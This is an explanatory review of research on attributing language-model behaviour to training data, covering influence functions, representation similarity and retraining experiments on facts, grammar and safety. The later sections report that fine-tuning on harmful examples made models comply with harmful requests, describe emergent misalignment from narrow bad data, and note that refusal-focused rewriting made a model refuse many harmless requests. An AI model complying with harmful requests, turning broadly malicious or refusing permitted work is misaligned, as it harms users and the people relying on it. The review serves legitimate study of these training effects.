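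In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by influence, then looked for answers in the top 500. They found the answer for 55% of factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of scale. For simple mathematical problems, they found the answer 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

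These results may mean that the scores miss the documents the model learned the fact from, or that the model learned much of what it needed from documents that don't state the fact.

Some of TrackStar's results clearly look like failures. Its top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Other results fit the second reading. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu. A model that links the name with Ethiopia could answer with the capital without having learned anything about the man. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

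The results on mathematical problems also suggest that models learn from documents that don't contain the answer. For 16 of the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the smaller model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating slopes. For the larger model, this was true of all 20. A document's scores on different problems of the same type were correlated, as we would expect if the document taught a method. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

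But Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of the pretraining data. If the document that taught a fact wasn't in that sample, no method could have found it. The model also answered half of their factual questions wrongly, and a document with the right answer wouldn't necessarily support a wrong one.

### Training with and without the evidence

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed from the training data every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical phenomenon or fact. They trained one model on the full data and another on what remained. If only the first model gets a query right, the removed sentences probably made the difference. They could then check whether attribution methods rank those sentences highly.

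The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar queries were pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, covering four phenomena:

- sentences with "there" and a quantifier ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself")
- limits on where question words can appear ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
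- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore")

Filtering the data made the larger models clearly worse at grammar. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. But the larger models still got most sentences with "there" right, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

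Sindlinger and colleagues removed training sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and some that mention only one. A model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia text correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. The model trained on the filtered text got only 261 of these wrong, so it still got about 400 right. It may have learned them from indirect evidence or from sentences that the filter missed. It also got right roughly 160 facts that the unfiltered model got wrong, partly because filtering removed some competing answers. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the gains and losses could be noise.

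The attribution tests used the queries that only the full model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million training sentences for both the correct and the incorrect version of each query, then ranked them by the difference between the two scores. For example, if one training sentence scores 0.8 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.7 for "The boy hurt herself", and another scores 0.5 and 0.1, the second ranks higher because its difference is larger. The first scores higher for the correct sentence, but much of that score could come from the words "the boy hurt", which both versions share.

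The table shows what share of the top ten sentences came from the relevant group. For each setting, it gives the result from the best of three methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain gradient comparison), using the models trained on the most data.

| Setting | Best attribution method | BM25 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | up to 86% | worse |
| Question words | up to 51% | about equal |
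| Words such as "anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | up to 30% | better (100%) |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | worse |

Even the lowest figures are far above chance. If 100 of 5 million sentences support a fact, a randomly chosen sentence has a 0.002% chance of supporting it. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while the plain gradient comparison was weakest. More training data made little difference to most of the grammar results, but precision on reflexive pronouns was considerably higher in the models trained on less data.

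The BM25 results depend heavily on ranking by difference. The reflexive example differs only in "himself" and "herself", so keyword search finds sentences with the right pronoun. For a fact, only the answer differs, so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France. BM25 did much better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct version alone, which is the ranking people would have to use if they didn't know which wrong answer to compare with. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the attribution methods worked well only when they ranked by difference.

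Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar contained something relevant, such as a negative without "anymore". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length probably favours such fragments, because a single name makes up so much of a short text.

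The methods find the sentences that affected the model's output, but they also rank many others highly, and the experiment can't show whether those others mattered. Precision also doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing sentences. It was highest for sentences with "there", but removing those had little effect on the larger models.

### Removing sentences that only hint at the rule

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested those other sentences directly. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it (2.5% of the data) and retrained from scratch. Each new model had the same starting parameters and data order as the original.

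They computed influence on the margin, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. Their measure gives more weight to pairs with small or negative margins. A pair with a margin of 0 counts about 75 times as much as one with a margin of 5, so the scores mostly reflect preferences that could easily change.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Since accuracy counts the pairs with a positive margin, the removals changed which sentence the models preferred. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect.

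The damage was also specific to the phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's. This is strong evidence for the second reading, at least for grammar in small models. Sentences that don't contain a construction can help a model learn it, and influence functions can find them.

For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction, and this did less harm. But they chose those sentences at random and left many similar ones in the data, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more.

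The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the new sentence pairs came from the same templates as the ones used for scoring, and accuracy fell furthest on phenomena that the models had barely learned. Part of the effect may be a change in how the models respond to those templates. The experiment tested groups of 60,000 sentences, so it doesn't show that any particular sentence mattered. It required 270 trained models and about 5,700 hours of processor time, which explains why nobody does this for large models.

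### When comparing representations works better

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on small mixed datasets and checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same category as the query. They compared three gradient methods, including DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, with RepSim, which looks for training examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to the query's. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

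| Task | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find harmful examples (half of the data) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Find harmful examples (8% of the data) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Match one of five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Match one of ten grammar exercises | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Match one of ten arithmetic problems | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

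In the second row, a random choice would be right about 8% of the time, so two of the methods did far worse than chance. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could cause this. Chang and colleagues' results also got much worse when they stopped scaling gradients to the same length.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is that damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, because the Hessian of a large model has few directions with much curvature. LiSSA and plain gradients did give nearly identical results, but the argument holds only for the flat directions. With damping of 0.1, the inverse Hessian scales a gradient by 10 in a flat direction and by 0.099 in a direction with a curvature of 10. Training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, where the correction matters most.

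Another reason is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. In the experiments, the accuracy of the gradient methods varied between checkpoints, while RepSim stayed accurate.

They consider the third reason the most fundamental. Influence functions estimate changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters the same distance (0.13) as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made it comply with most harmful requests. This is a weak argument against influence scores because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, so they depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

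The tests are also indirect, since they assume that the most influential examples come from the query's own category. Li and colleagues did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected. Models trained on the examples RepSim selected did better on emotions and grammar, but all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

Ruis and colleagues got more encouraging results by removing examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension questions, then removed the 2,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned the original model again. Accuracy was 38% without the examples chosen by EK-FAC, 43% without those chosen by gradient dot products, and 57% without a random 2,000. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC also lowered accuracy the most on a set of multiple-choice questions, though the differences were smaller. Ruis and colleagues measured accuracy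 on the same 50 questions they had used to compute the scores, so it isn't clear how far the effect extends to other questions.

### Repeated facts and confident tokens

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* investigates why attribution fails by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. In one task, the model learns functions that each return a constant value. As the number of documents about each function rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the query reduced TRAK's share almost to zero. Keyword search stayed accurate because each function had a distinctive name. RepSim did badly throughout.

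If the scores estimate leave-one-out effects, some of their fall with repetition may be correct, because removing one document has little effect when others contain the same fact.

But the paper also identifies a problem with how the methods combine the tokens of a document. Only a few tokens usually state the fact, and averaging over the whole document hides their contribution. Cross-entropy makes this worse. If the model gives a training token the probability p, then

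gradient of the cross-entropy loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

A token's gradient is multiplied by 0.01 if its probability is 0.99, and by 0.8 if its probability is 0.2. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute almost nothing once the model has learned it well. Example D in the toy data is an extreme case, with an influence of zero.

The paper's remedy is to use the gradient of the log-odds, which leaves out the factor 1 − p, and average only the highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, gradient dot products found 1% of the right documents with the usual method, 35% with log-odds alone, 30% with averaging the top ten tokens alone, and 100% with both changes.

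A retraining test on real facts supports the change to log-odds. When researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with log-odds scores, compared with 8% with the original scores. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%, but choosing the top tokens made little difference in this test. The new scores don't follow the influence formula, which requires the gradient of the actual training loss. They may work better because the test measures the effect of retraining rather than of a small change to the finished model.

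### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

Researchers often want to explain a general tendency, such as why a model has started giving harmful advice. A single answer is a poor query for this because it contains many details unrelated to the tendency. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They choose a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil", and estimate how each training example affects activity along it.

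One query was about how to get revenge, and the model's violent reply also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while the concept version picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed examples using each method's ranking, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. All the methods had some success, and the concept scores worked best across the datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked most harmful could produce a more evil model than training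 on everything.

Faster methods were often nearly as good. The simplest one measures how strongly each training example activates the evil direction, without computing any gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the concept scores took about 1,170 seconds. On a real set of assistant conversations, fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that this method ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as using all the data, and the evil rating fell from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But the method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of incorrect math solutions, which don't look evil even though they can make the model behave badly.

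### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares three ways of using the same influence scores during fine-tuning. It measures how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer questions that have no known answer. It uses EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of training examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. The three ways are to delete these examples, double their weight, or keep each instruction and rewrite the response.

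Deleting or upweighting the selected examples was not reliably more effective than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Rewriting the responses had much larger and more consistent effects. A second experiment tested safety in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841.

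| Change to the examples | Should encourage refusal | Should discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples predicted to encourage refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of examples predicted to discourage it made the model slightly safer. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the predictions. Rewriting the responses so that they comply had by far the largest effect, especially on the examples selected to encourage refusal. Rewriting the responses so that they refuse helped more on some other safety tests, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

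The success of rewriting doesn't show that the influence estimates were accurate. A new response changes the example's gradient, so the original score doesn't predict the rewritten example's effect. The scores may just pick out instructions related to the behaviour, where a new response matters more than on an unrelated one. For unanswerable questions, choosing examples by their internal representations worked about as well as choosing them by influence score when the new responses discouraged declining to answer, but not when they encouraged it.

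Dai and colleagues also removed 2.5% of the training data and saw much larger effects. They trained small models from scratch, so the models had to learn the grammar from the sentences that remained. A fine-tuned model may already have learned to refuse during pretraining, and its other fine-tuning examples may teach the same behaviour. Deleting examples can then have little effect even if the scores correctly identify relevant ones. Inaccurate estimates could also be part of the problem, since MAGIC's exact derivatives predicted the effects of removing small random sets of examples very well when Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B.
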